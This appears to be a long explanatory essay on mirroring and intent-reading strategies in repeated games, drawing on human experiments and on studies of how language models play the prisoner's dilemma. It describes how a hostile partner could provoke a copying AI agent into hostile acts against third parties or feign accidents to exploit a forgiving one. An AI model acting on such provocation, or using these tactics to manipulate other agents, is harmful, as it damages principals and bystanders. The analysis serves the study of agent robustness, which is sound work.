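A copying agent makes the two scores equal, but its partner decides what they are. If the partner always cooperates, both average 3 points per round. If it alternates between cooperating and defecting, both average 2.5, and if it always defects, both average 1. A partner that cares only about its own points from a long game will therefore cooperate.

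The guarantee weakens when players can misread each other's moves. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda (2025) notes that tit-for-tat then generally stops equalizing scores. At low error rates the partner gains little per round, but its total lead can now grow without limit. For example, if a mirror misreads one move in 100, a partner that always defects gains 5 points on it each time the mirror mistakes a defection for cooperation, or 0.05 points a round on average.

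### The price of a hostile act

Suppose the mirror and its partner have been cooperating, and the partner wants the mirror to defect k times in a row before both return to cooperating. The partner only has to defect k times and then cooperate again.

| Round | Partner | Mirror | Points (partner, mirror) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 to k | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 in each round |
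| k + 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| k + 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

In the first k + 1 rounds, each side earns 5 + (k − 1), or k + 4, points. Mutual cooperation would have earned each side 3(k + 1) points, so each loses 2k − 1 points through the quarrel. That loss is 1 point for a single hostile act and 19 points for ten in a row.

The partner gives up fewer points per hostile act if the acts don't have to be consecutive. By alternating between defection and cooperation, it gets one hostile act from the mirror every two rounds and gives up 1 point each time. Ten hostile acts then lose the partner 10 points but take 20 rounds instead of 11. A partner that intends to leave can also avoid losing points to make peace. If it defects twice and walks away, it earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation, and still gets one hostile act. The mirror earns 1 point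 over those two rounds instead of 6.

As long as the game is likely to continue, a partner that cares only about its score has no reason to start such a quarrel, but a partner with an aim outside the game might have one. It could provoke the mirroring agent into dumping stock at prices that hurt a third seller, or into delaying deliveries that a rival's contract depends on. It might only want a record of the agent behaving badly to show to a customer or a regulator.

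The best strategy for such a partner depends on how much it values a hostile act. If each one is worth b extra points, the partner averages 3 points a round by cooperating, 2.5 + b/2 by alternating, and 1 + b by always defecting. It does best by cooperating if b is below 1, by alternating if b is between 1 and 3, and by always defecting if b is above 3. Deliberate alternation would be hard to detect because it looks just like an accidental retaliation echo.

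These figures assume that the partner loses something by making the hostile move. But a mirror may also copy tone, and the partner loses nothing by sending an insult. The two sides' stakes can also differ. If the mirror's principal has ten times as much at stake as the partner does, the partner can inflict a loss of 10 points by giving up 1.

A partner willing to accept a loss can also provoke a reciprocator, which retaliates when someone deliberately harms it. But the partner has to do real harm. A curt message or a token move with no effect gives a reciprocator little reason to retaliate, whereas a mirror would copy either one. Complete logs would help both kinds of agent because they show who defected first. A partner trying to make the agent look hostile would presumably publish only the agent's half of the log.

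### Leading a mirror into cooperation

A well-meaning partner can use the same control to start cooperation when it is stuck in mutual defection with a mirror. If the partner cooperates once, it earns 0 that round instead of 1. The mirror cooperates in the next round, and if the partner does too, both earn 3. Over the two rounds, the partner earns one point more than if it had kept defecting. The mirror stays 5 points ahead because it defected when the partner first cooperated, so the partner must be willing to finish slightly behind.

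Two mirrors can't restore each other's cooperation this way. A partner that tries to cooperate in every round can also keep errors from spreading. With a 1% error rate on each side, a mirror cooperates with such a partner about 98% of the time, while cooperation between two mirrors would fall toward 50%. Cooperating unconditionally is usually risky, but a mirror won't exploit it.

The behavior a mirroring agent copies from its partner may not be good for everyone else. A supplier's agent could lead it to deal fairly, but a competing seller could lead it to keep prices high. Experiments that script one side's moves could test whether language models follow a lead in this way.

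### Where the protection fails

The bookkeeping fails if moves have no fixed values. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. If a mirror is about to play rock, its partner plays paper. The mirror copies paper in the next round, so the partner plays scissors. The partner wins every round this way, and its lead grows without limit.

A small change in payoffs can make a safe game unsafe. Ueda compares two games, each with three possible moves, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. In both, the partner can cycle through the moves and win 1 point from the mirror in two of every three rounds. In the safe game, the partner loses 2 points in the third round, which cancels its gains. In the unsafe game, the third round is a tie, so the partner gains an average of two-thirds of a point per round.

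In an example from Duersch and colleagues, the partner repeatedly plays the moves A, B and C in that order. It loses 1 point relative to the mirror when it plays B against A, gains 10 when it plays C against B, and loses 1 again when it plays A against C, so its lead grows by 8 points every three rounds. This is similar to a negotiator making small concessions to set up one large gain.

An agent that copied its partner only when the partner had just earned more would be safe in this game. Once it played C, it would keep playing C, because neither of the other moves earns more than C when played against it. Paying some attention to payoffs, as a reciprocator must anyway, can therefore prevent this kind of exploitation. This rule, called "imitate-if-better", does not help in rock-paper-scissors itself. Duersch and colleagues proved that an opponent can exploit it without limit if and only if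 the differences between the players' payoffs contain a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

Imitate-if-better also applies to larger groups, where tit-for-tat has no single definition because there are several partners to copy. Ueda (2023) showed in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* that the rule remains unbeatable in some games with more than two players, including one where players choose whether to pay for a public good. But free riders always earn more than contributors in that game, so the agent would stop contributing after meeting one free rider and never start again.

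If the two sides have different roles, an opponent can beat a copying agent even when each side has only two moves. Suppose a defender can guard one of two servers and an attacker chooses which to attack. If the defender guards whichever server the attacker chose last time, the attacker can win every round by alternating between them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the game isn't symmetric. Duersch and colleagues make the same point about matching pennies, a simple game with the same structure.

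Unequal payoffs can also give the partner a reason to alternate between defection and cooperation, even if it has no aim outside the game. Suppose the partner gets 7 points instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, while the mirror's payoffs stay the same. By alternating, the partner averages 3.5 points per round instead of the 3 it gets from steady cooperation, and the mirror averages 2.5. The mirror does even worse if the cooperative move has a different name for each side, as in the earlier example with L and R. Ueda leaves open when tit-for-tat works well in asymmetric games.

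Copying someone other than the partner is even riskier. Ueda imagines an employee who decides how much apple juice to produce and, to save effort, copies a colleague who does the same job for orange juice in a nearly identical market. The copying employee is sure to do at least as well as her colleague only if each person's payoff depends on their own move alone. Ueda calls such cases "almost nonsense situations". The two employees face different competitors, so the same move can earn them different payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the colleague might earn 3 points by cooperating with a cooperator, while the employee who copies him earns 0 against a defector. A company's sales agents could have the same problem if they copied one another's concessions to different customers.

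### Excusing accidents, real and feigned

A reciprocator that excuses apparent accidents is better protected than a mirror against some conflicts started by outsiders. Suppose an outsider alters one message between two agents so that one of them seems to have defected. Two mirrors would then keep retaliating in turn, while the outsider would lose nothing in the game. Two reciprocators that recognized the error would go on cooperating.

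However, a partner can exploit such an agent by disguising its defections as errors. If the disguise always works, the partner earns 5 points every round and the agent earns 0. If the agent sometimes detects the disguise and retaliates once, the partner still gains from feigning errors whenever the disguise works more than one time in three. The same limit applies to an agent that forgives at random, because the partner's gain depends only on its chance of escaping retaliation.

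A partner can't exploit a mirroring agent by making excuses, because the agent ignores them. Forgiving agents lack the mirroring agent's guarantee that an opponent can't keep pulling further ahead. According to Duersch and colleagues, Grim Trigger and even permanent defection have this guarantee, but tit-for-two-tats and Pavlov don't. For example, an opponent that defects every second round keeps pulling further ahead of tit-for-two-tats.

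The agent can limit its losses by capping the number of apparent accidents it excuses. Suppose honest partners make errors on 1% of their moves, and the agent excuses up to three apparent accidents in every 100 rounds. An honest partner would exceed this limit in just under 2% of 100-round stretches. A dishonest partner that makes no real errors could feign three accidents in each stretch. It would gain 6 points, and the agent would lose 9, or 0.09 points a round. Two mirrors with the same 1% error rate eventually lose 0.75 points a round each, so an agent cheated this way still does much better than a mirror paired with another mirror.

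This calculation depends on knowing the partner's real error rate. A dishonest partner could claim from the start that its connection is poor to get a larger allowance. A delivery log that the partner can't edit would be better protection, because the agent could excuse real faults without taking the partner's word for them. The partner could still cause real faults, for instance by using an unreliable connection for commitments it would rather not keep.

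## Simulated agents and human subjects: whether reading intent prevents the spiral

Without a reliable delivery log, an agent has to estimate its partner's intent from the partner's actions. The case against mirroring depends on the assumption that agents that make such estimates escalate conflicts less than agents that copy. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on simple programs and on people, and it holds only under certain conditions.

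### Programs that estimate what a partner meant

Mahadew and Shock built two learning programs for the prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoffs as before. One, the intent-reader, treats its partner's intention as hidden and each move as a noisy sign of it. The other, the face-value learner, has no way to represent an accidental move. Both use active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent keeps a statistical model of its surroundings and chooses actions likely to bring good outcomes or useful information. Neither program starts with information about how its partner reacts. Both count what the partner does after each outcome, periodically update their estimates, and plan a few rounds ahead.

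Every intended move had a fixed chance of being reversed, set between 0 and 25% in steps of five percentage points. Each program played 5,000-round matches against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift, and the researchers repeated every match with 30 random seeds.

Without errors, both programs cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves. At a 5% error rate, two intent-readers cooperated with each other in 80% of rounds, clearly more than two face-value learners did. At 10%, the two programs did about equally well. As the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the intent-readers' cooperation fell sharply to 25% of rounds, while the face-value learners declined gradually and did better.

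The face-value learner learns how its partner responds and plans accordingly, whereas a mirror only copies, so beating this learner does not show that reading intent beats copying. By the earlier arithmetic, two perfect mirrors both cooperate in 25% of rounds in the long run at any error rate above zero. The table compares the intent-readers' results with calculated figures for three other pairs.

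| Error rate | Two intent-readers | Two perfect mirrors | Two copiers that forgive one defection in three | Two agents that always mean to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 25% | 77% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 25% | 62% | 81% |
| 15% | 25% | 25% | 52% | 72% |

The last column shows the most cooperation any pair could achieve by always trying to cooperate, since some moves go wrong. Intent-readers do far better than perfect mirrors at error rates of 5% and 10%. At 15% they cooperate no more often than mirrors and earn slightly less, about 2.11 points a round against 2.25, because more of their remaining rounds end in mutual defection. In shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the programs, the intent-readers' cooperation fell to 13 or 14% at error rates of 20 and 25%, about half the rate mirrors would reach.

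The copiers that sometimes forgive challenge the assumption more strongly. They estimate nothing, yet they match the intent-readers at 5% and 10% and do twice as well at 15%. But forgiving one defection in three is too generous when moves can go wrong. Errors weaken the link between defecting and being punished, so a calculating partner could gain by defecting occasionally.

### How much trust it takes to excuse a defection

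The intent-reader's rule for excusing a defection is easiest to follow for an agent that judges one round at a time. Suppose it expects its partner to mean cooperation with probability p, and moves go wrong with probability ε. When it sees a defection, there are two possible explanations. The partner may have meant to cooperate and slipped, which has probability εp, or it may have meant to defect and succeeded, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). The accident is the likelier explanation only if

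p > 1 − ε

At a 5% error rate, the agent must therefore have been more than 95% confident of cooperation before it saw the defection. After 500 rounds of self-play, the intent-readers' confidence after mutual cooperation averaged 95.4%, just enough. At a 10% error rate, they needed more than 90% confidence and had 90.7%. At a 15% error rate, they needed more than 85%, but their confidence averaged 76.1%, so the chance that a defection was an accident was about 36%.

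Under this condition, rarer errors make each defection harder to excuse. If only one move in 100 goes wrong, the agent needs to be more than 99% confident of its partner to excuse a defection. An agent with a good connection and an unfamiliar partner will therefore probably treat the first defection as an attack, even if it was a fault. A low error rate still helps, because it gives trust time to build up between accidents.

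The intent-readers in the self-play experiments planned five rounds ahead, which let them weigh several moves together. Mahadew and Shock calculate that such an agent can attribute up to two defections in five rounds to error, at all three error rates. A partner that meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit at least 97% of the time, so the agents could still tell accidents from attacks at a 15% error rate. The chance that the partner would keep meaning to cooperate for five rounds in a row fell from 79% at the lowest error rate to 61% at the middle one and about 26% at the highest. These figures are very close to the cooperation rates in the table, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points are too few to establish the relationship.

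### How accurate reading keeps a quarrel going

The collapse begins when agent A means to cooperate but defects by accident. B's confidence in A, which was barely above the threshold for cooperating, falls below it, so B defects on purpose. A correctly judges this defection to be intentional and retaliates, and B correctly judges the retaliation to be intentional too. Both agents count these hostile moves, so each becomes less confident in the other and quicker to retaliate next time.

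Mahadew and Shock conclude that the spiral results from the accuracy of the agents' inferences. That is true of every step except the first, where B misread an accident. The agents also estimate only whether the partner meant to defect, not why, which would matter to most people. If A could work out that B was retaliating for what looked like an attack, it would have a reason to let the retaliation pass, as a contrite agent does. The experiment therefore tests a fairly limited kind of intent-reading, and a more capable reciprocator might avoid the collapse.

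Cooperation did not collapse suddenly when an intent-reader played tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat has no estimate of its partner to revise, however many accidents came before. The intent-reader cooperated in 70% of rounds at a 10% error rate, and it kept an advantage over the face-value learner until the error rate reached 25%. Cooperation still declined considerably as errors increased. In the tuning runs, it was 38% at an error rate of 15% and 15% at an error rate of 25%.

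Initial trust had a large effect on cooperation in self-play. Mahadew and Shock gave some intent-readers starting estimates that favored reciprocity, and at a 15% error rate these agents cooperated in 71% of rounds, almost the maximum that errors allow. Agents whose starting estimates favored defection cooperated in 14%. The researchers varied these estimates only in self-play, so they did not test how much a dishonest partner could take from a trusting agent by feigning accidents.

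Intent-readers also cooperated more when they updated their picture of the partner less often. In the tuning runs at a 5% error rate, they cooperated 16% of the time when they updated every five rounds and 82% when they updated every 50. Frequent updating gives a short run of bad luck too much influence. But face-value learners that planned equally far ahead also improved, from 16% to 62%, so a good part of this gain does not come from reading intent.

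Two features of the comparison favor the intent-reader. Mahadew and Shock gave the true error rate to the intent-reader but not to the face-value learner. They acknowledge that a face-value learner whose starting estimates account for noise recovers much of the intent-reader's advantage, although it learns less accurately. An agent negotiating by email would rarely know how often its partner's messages fail to convey what the partner intended. The prisoner's dilemma also makes intentions unusually important, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. When the researchers switched to the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the intent-reader's advantage largely disappeared, and so did the sudden collapse.

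### People who see intentions and people who have to guess

People are better than these programs at guessing one another's reasons, so experiments with human players are a useful check. In the most direct one, *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber had people play repeated games in which moves sometimes went wrong but each player could see what the other had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. Most players responded only to the intention, not the move, which is the reverse of mirroring. When cooperation paid well, some also forgave an attempted defection if an error had turned it into a good outcome.

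This strongly supports the idea that knowing a partner's intentions prevents quarrels. However, it corresponds to agents that share a perfect error log, and most agents will be closer to the players in an earlier experiment, who had to guess what their partners intended. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so games averaged about eight rounds. The computer reversed zero, one in 16 or one in eight moves on average, and the players knew which rate applied. Players could see when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

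The researchers also varied how much cooperation was worth. The table covers the games in which a cooperative move gave the partner four times what the player gave up.

| Error rate | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| One in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| One in eight | 66% | 32% | 59% |

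A perfect mirror would score zero in the first column, because it always retaliates. Once the players knew that errors were possible, they let most first defections pass, often waiting for a second or third before retaliating. Many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Waiting is a rough way of reading intentions, since one defection could easily be an accident but three in a row are unlikely to be. It also takes a longer memory than a mirror has. The researchers estimated that 65% of players used strategies based on more than one previous round when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none.

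When the error rate doubled from one in 16 to one in eight, players became, if anything, less patient, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues. Overall cooperation fell by 23 points. This resembles the more severe decline among the simulated intent-readers, but nobody has shown that the two had the same cause.

Players were much less lenient when cooperation returned only 1.5 times its cost than when it returned more, and permanent defection was then both the most common strategy and the most profitable. When cooperation returned four times its cost, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of the strategies people used. Ordinary tit-for-tat would have earned only about 2% less, while Grim Trigger would have earned 19% less and permanent defection 29% less. Tit-for-tat did well here because many of the other players were forgiving, which ended cycles of retaliation that another copying player would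 have continued.

Fudenberg and colleagues also asked whether lenient players were simply kinder. At the end of each session, players divided a sum of money with a stranger who had no say, in what economists call a dictator game. How much they gave did not predict how lenient they had been. The researchers concluded that people were lenient mainly because it earned them more money, which suggests that a program could be lenient for the same reason, without concern for its partner. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

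Players who can't see each other's intentions might state them instead. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players say which move they had intended, and they were free to lie. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the payoff from cooperating was high and reduced it when the payoff was lower. So letting AI agents explain accidents could do harm where cooperation is already fragile.

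### Returning more than one received

In all of these games, defection was the harshest possible reply. When replies can vary in severity, a reciprocator also has to judge how severe the partner's act was, and two human experiments suggest that people judge it too harshly.

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each participant rested their left index finger in a support with a force sensor on top of the finger, and their partner pressed on the sensor for three seconds. A motor delivered the first push, a light 0.25 newtons. The experimenters told each participant to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither partner knew what the other had been told.

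The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn. Over eight turns it increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the first push. In the earlier model of escalation, this means each person returned about 1.38 times the force they received, so a full exchange multiplied it by 1.9.

Shergill and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the cause. Twelve people felt a push from the motor and then tried to reproduce it on their own finger. They consistently pushed too hard when they pressed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. The researchers explain that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and weakens them, so a push feels about half as strong to the person who makes it.

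Six pairs are a small sample, but the increase was statistically significant within each pair. The participants had been told to mirror their partners, so their escalation came from biased perception and not from resentment. A reciprocator that tried to return equal harm would overshoot in the same way if it perceived its own acts as milder than equal acts by its partner. Agents that exchange prices can avoid the problem because both sides see the same number. This experiment can't show whether language models underestimate the sharpness of their own messages as people underestimate the force of their own pushes.

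Resentment is the more likely cause in an experiment with money. Keysar and colleagues' *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008) compares how people repay giving and taking when both leave them with the same amount. Medical Xpress' report on the research, *The more you take the more you lose* (2008), describes a version with 40 students and imaginary money. In one group, a player who had $100 gave $50 to a partner. When the roles were reversed, the partner gave back $49.50 on average. In the other group, the partner started with the $100 and the player took $50, which again left each with $50. When those roles were reversed, the partners left the player with only $42.

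An agent that mirrored its partner, or looked only at the outcome, would have taken $50 in return. These people took about $58 because they judged the act by what it seemed to express. When people rated the acts, they considered giving more generous than taking, sometimes even when the taking left them with more money. Keysar told Scientific American that people thought someone who gave them $50 was more generous than someone who took only $30 of their $100, which left them with $70.

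Taking also escalated when the exchange continued, with players becoming greedier each turn. The same happened when the researchers ran the game with people in downtown Chicago, who kept real money from a $10 stake. Keysar's explanation is that a person who takes something does not appreciate how strongly the other feels it, so the retaliation seems excessive to the taker and provokes a stronger response.

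The gap between $50 and $42 is modest, and a single reply in a laboratory game is very different from a feud. *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* offers some support, citing a 2002 experiment by Offerman which found that people are more likely to punish bad intentions than to reward good ones. But researchers disagree about whether reciprocity usually escalates. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, contrast theories in which reciprocity intensifies over time with theories in which people repay what they received in kind.

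This evidence weakens the case for reciprocity because judging the partner's intentions, which is part of the definition of genuine reciprocity, made the students harsher than a mirror would have been. A program need not share human resentment, and a developer could build a reciprocator that never returns more harm than it received. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, including their quarrels, so it would be unwise to assume that it reciprocates in proportion.

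### Fewer quarrels, but possibly worse ones

Reading intentions therefore has two effects that can work against each other. It prevents some quarrels from starting, because the agent excuses accidents. Once a quarrel is under way, though, the hostile acts are deliberate, so an agent that reads intentions correctly has no accidents to excuse, and the course of the quarrel depends on how severely it replies.

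Suppose that ten accidents occur, each of severity 1. A pair of exact mirrors turns each accident into a quarrel in which every reply also has severity 1. A pair of reciprocators excuses nine of the accidents, but in the one remaining quarrel each reply is 1.16 times as severe as the act before it, the same ratio as $58 to $50. Through the first 23 replies, the reciprocators' single quarrel does less total harm than the mirrors' ten. Its total becomes larger with the 24th reply, which is about 35 times as severe as the original accident.

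Which pair is safer depends on how long quarrels last. If someone steps in after ten replies, the reciprocators are much safer, causing about 25 units of harm compared with the mirrors' 100. If two agents can exchange hundreds of messages before anyone checks, even a slight tendency to overreact would outweigh the benefit of excusing most accidents.

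## Repeated games between language models: how far they copy, and what copies do to each other

Those experiments used learning programs and human players, so they can't show what a language model does when its partner turns hostile. To find out, researchers have had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, often against copies of themselves. The models react to their partners, but few mirror them, and the same model can appear to mirror its partner in one experiment and behave very differently in another.

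### Habit and reaction

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports 10,000 ten-round games, 2,000 for each of five commercial models. Both players in a game ran on the same model and moved simultaneously. Their prompt described a criminal interrogation, gave the number of rounds, and listed every earlier move and penalty. Each player had a one-line persona, cooperative or selfish, that its partner could not see. Cooperation varied with penalty size and prompt language, so the figures below average over many settings.

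R is reaction strength (the paper calls it "reciprocity") and P is self-persistence, as before. The last two columns, calculated from R and P, show how much of a disturbance is left after one round.

| Model | R | P | Left of a shared disturbance (P + R) | Left of a difference between the copies (P − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 42% | 14% |
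| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 74% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 88% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | 65% | 84% |
| Perfect mirror | 1 | 0 | 100% | −100% |

None of the five models came close to mirroring its partner. Each model's own last move influenced its next move more than its partner's last move did, although the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely distinguishable from zero. Qwen3 was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated, as was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (R = −0.17), a sixth model that the paper reports separately.

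A common shortcut would have misrepresented these models. It considers only rounds in which the players chose differently, and takes the model's cooperation rate after its partner exploited it minus its rate after it exploited its partner, or p(CD) − p(DC). Both players' moves differ between those two situations, so the result is exactly P − R, the effect of the model's own cooperation minus the effect of its partner's. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it is 0.40, which looks like a habit of rewarding defection, even though the model was more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated.

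P − R shows how a difference between two copies develops. A lasting retaliation echo needs a P − R close to −1, but the value is positive for all five models, so on average defections were not passing back and forth. In four of the models, a shared disturbance outlasts a difference. Between two copies of Grok, a shared disturbance takes more than five rounds to halve, which is half the game. If both copies open by defecting, they will probably cooperate less than usual for most of the ten rounds. A pair with high P and low R therefore tends to keep its opening pattern.

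When one copy of Qwen3 exploits another, the exploited copy doesn't retaliate, which avoids a spiral. But without retaliation, a difference between the copies' behavior takes about four rounds to halve. One copy can keep exploiting the other in the meantime, and the exploited copy's principal does badly.

These calculations assume that the two influences add together. This is nearly true for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok but less true for Claude, which responded more strongly to its partner after cooperating than after defecting.

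The personas are a more serious complication, because they can make P look larger than it is. Suppose a model cooperates 85% of the time under one persona and 15% under the other, regardless of what happens in the game. A player that has just cooperated probably has the first persona, so it will probably cooperate again. Pooling the two kinds of player gives P = 0.49, although neither kind's choices depend on its own last move. Qwen3 roughly fits this description, since its cooperation differed between personas by 68 to 91 percentage points, and it cooperated more when told to be selfish. R doesn't have this problem, because each persona met both personas equally often.

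A player that repeats its own last move can follow one accidental defection with several more, whereas a player with a fixed disposition returns to its usual rate of defection in the next round. The persona may explain much of what looks like habit in Qwen3.

Detecting tit-for-tat directly is no easier. Of four textbook rules, tit-for-tat was the closest match for between 9 and 13% of players, depending on the size of the penalties, and about 95% of those players broke each of the four rules at least once. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation equally well, and an agent that mirrors its partner would produce the same record if the partner never defected.

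### After one mistaken defection

Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each possible outcome of the previous round and asking the model for its next move, 50 times per outcome. This made the model respond to defections that might never have occurred in an actual game. The table gives the answers under their neutral prompt. It also gives a calculation of how long two copies that kept to these rates would take to return to mutual cooperation after one defected by mistake.

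| | Cooperates after both cooperated | After only its partner defected | After only it defected | After both defected | Average rounds until two copies recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mirror | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | No recovery without another error |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | No recovery without another error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No recovery without further errors |
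| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 |

After cooperating, four of the five models copied their partner's last move exactly, as a mirror would. They differed from a mirror, and from one another, mostly after defecting. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, which copying can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection, when a mirror would have defected again.

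Claude Sonnet 4 looks forgiving, and Pal and colleagues identify its answers with a rule called Forgiver. But two copies playing simultaneously would have a retaliation echo. Suppose copy A defects by mistake. In the next round, A cooperates because it exploited B, and B defects because A exploited it. The round after that, they swap moves, and they keep alternating. R is only 0.5 here, but P is −0.5, so P − R is −1, as it is for a mirror.

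The copies do have one advantage over mirrors, which is that the next error always ends the echo. Whichever move it changes, the result is mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and both copies cooperate after either. If errors are rare, the pair spends about half its time in an echo and half in full cooperation, averaging 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two mirrors.

Taking turns solves the problem for these copies, although it makes things worse for mirrors. If A defects by mistake, B defects in response. Because both have now defected, A cooperates. B has just defected against a cooperator, so it cooperates too. Claude Sonnet 4's answers would therefore work better in an exchange of messages than in the standard laboratory game.

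GPT-4o is the worst of the five at recovering from mistakes. It cooperated only after mutual cooperation, so after one mistake, two copies would defect until both erred in the same round. With a 1% error rate on each side, that takes about 10,000 rounds on average. Not all later models share this weakness, but of the other four, only Llama showed any tendency to keep cooperating after a first defection.

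Pal and colleagues also asked models for decisions based on the previous two rounds. When its partner had just exploited it, GPT-5 was willing to cooperate if it had itself exploited the partner one round earlier. A contrite agent does the same, accepting the defection as retaliation for its own. A mirror would defect regardless of its own earlier move, because the partner's last move was a defection. GPT-5's response is the best sign in these answers of a model responding to the reason for a move, although a fixed rule about two-round patterns would give the same result.

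This did not happen when the models actually played. Each model played all five, including a copy of itself, and when the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every player cooperated in every round. Copies can therefore cooperate fully even when their answers imply that a single mistake could end cooperation for good. A developer that tested GPT-4o only in these games, where no mistakes occurred, would find nothing wrong.

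### When the same model gives different answers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports conditional cooperation rates for 25 models, and many of them look much more like mirrors on this measure. The rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about contributing to a public good. Claude Opus 4.6 had the strongest reaction, and the table shows some of the others.

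| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | After partner defected | The paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
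| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

The paper's labels imply motives that the cooperation rates can't establish. The paper calls a model a grudge-holder if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 3% of the time after its partner defects. A model that always copies its partner's last move would qualify, with rates of 100% and 0%, even though it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Identifying a grudge would require measuring how the model responds after a partner that once defected has returned to cooperating.

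Claude Haiku 4.5's results differ greatly between this research and *Payoff scaling*. Its two rates are 63 percentage points apart here, but its R in the games between copies in *Payoff scaling* was only 0.24. Some of the gap comes from the method, because the 63 points don't hold the model's own last move fixed. But even if the two players' moves had always matched, ignoring the model's own move would have raised the figure only from R to P + R, which is 0.53. The rest of the gap must come from the different games, prompts and partners.

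Llama 3.3 70B changed even more. With Pal and colleagues' neutral prompt, its R works out to 0.58, the highest of their five models, but in this larger set of games it cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. A developer therefore can't establish once and for all whether a model mirrors its partners, and would have to test it in something close to the setting where it will be used.

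The most robust finding is that models rarely forgive a defection immediately. None of the 25 models cooperated more than about 24% of the time after one, and the nine larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stayed below 9%. The paper argues that rates of 4 to 9% prevent permanent mutual defection. Such rates do end it eventually, but two copies that each cooperate 4.5% of the time after a defection, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would take about 11 rounds on average before either one cooperated. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate, it would take well over 100 rounds.

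Claude Opus 4.6 also failed to return its partner's cooperation about 7% of the time. If two copies kept responding to cooperation and defection at the same rates, whatever their own last moves, cooperation between them would start at 100%, fall to about 59% by round 10, and eventually settle at 38%. This is only a projection, since the paper's larger models played only against scripted strategies, and some of the lapses may be specific to public-good games or to the last round. Still, it shows that a few unprovoked defections can do a lot of damage when the reaction to each one is so strong.

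### Tests that a mirror would fail

Models depart most clearly from mirroring when they have a reason to choose a different move from the one their partner just made. In the last round of a game with a known end, for example, nobody can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, and GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47% to under 2%. When GPT-5 knew which round was last in Pal and colleagues' games, it defected in that round and no other. A mirror would have copied its partner's cooperation from the round before, and a sincere reciprocator would have returned it, so these models were doing neither.

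Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round. The paper suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. Copying a cooperative partner would also produce last-round cooperation, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

Models can also react to information that a mirror would ignore. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against a scripted partner. Before the game, the model learned that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face. A partner with cooperative expressions looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, while one with competitive expressions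 showed the reverse. The partner's moves followed either a generous or an extortionate rule, regardless of its expressions.

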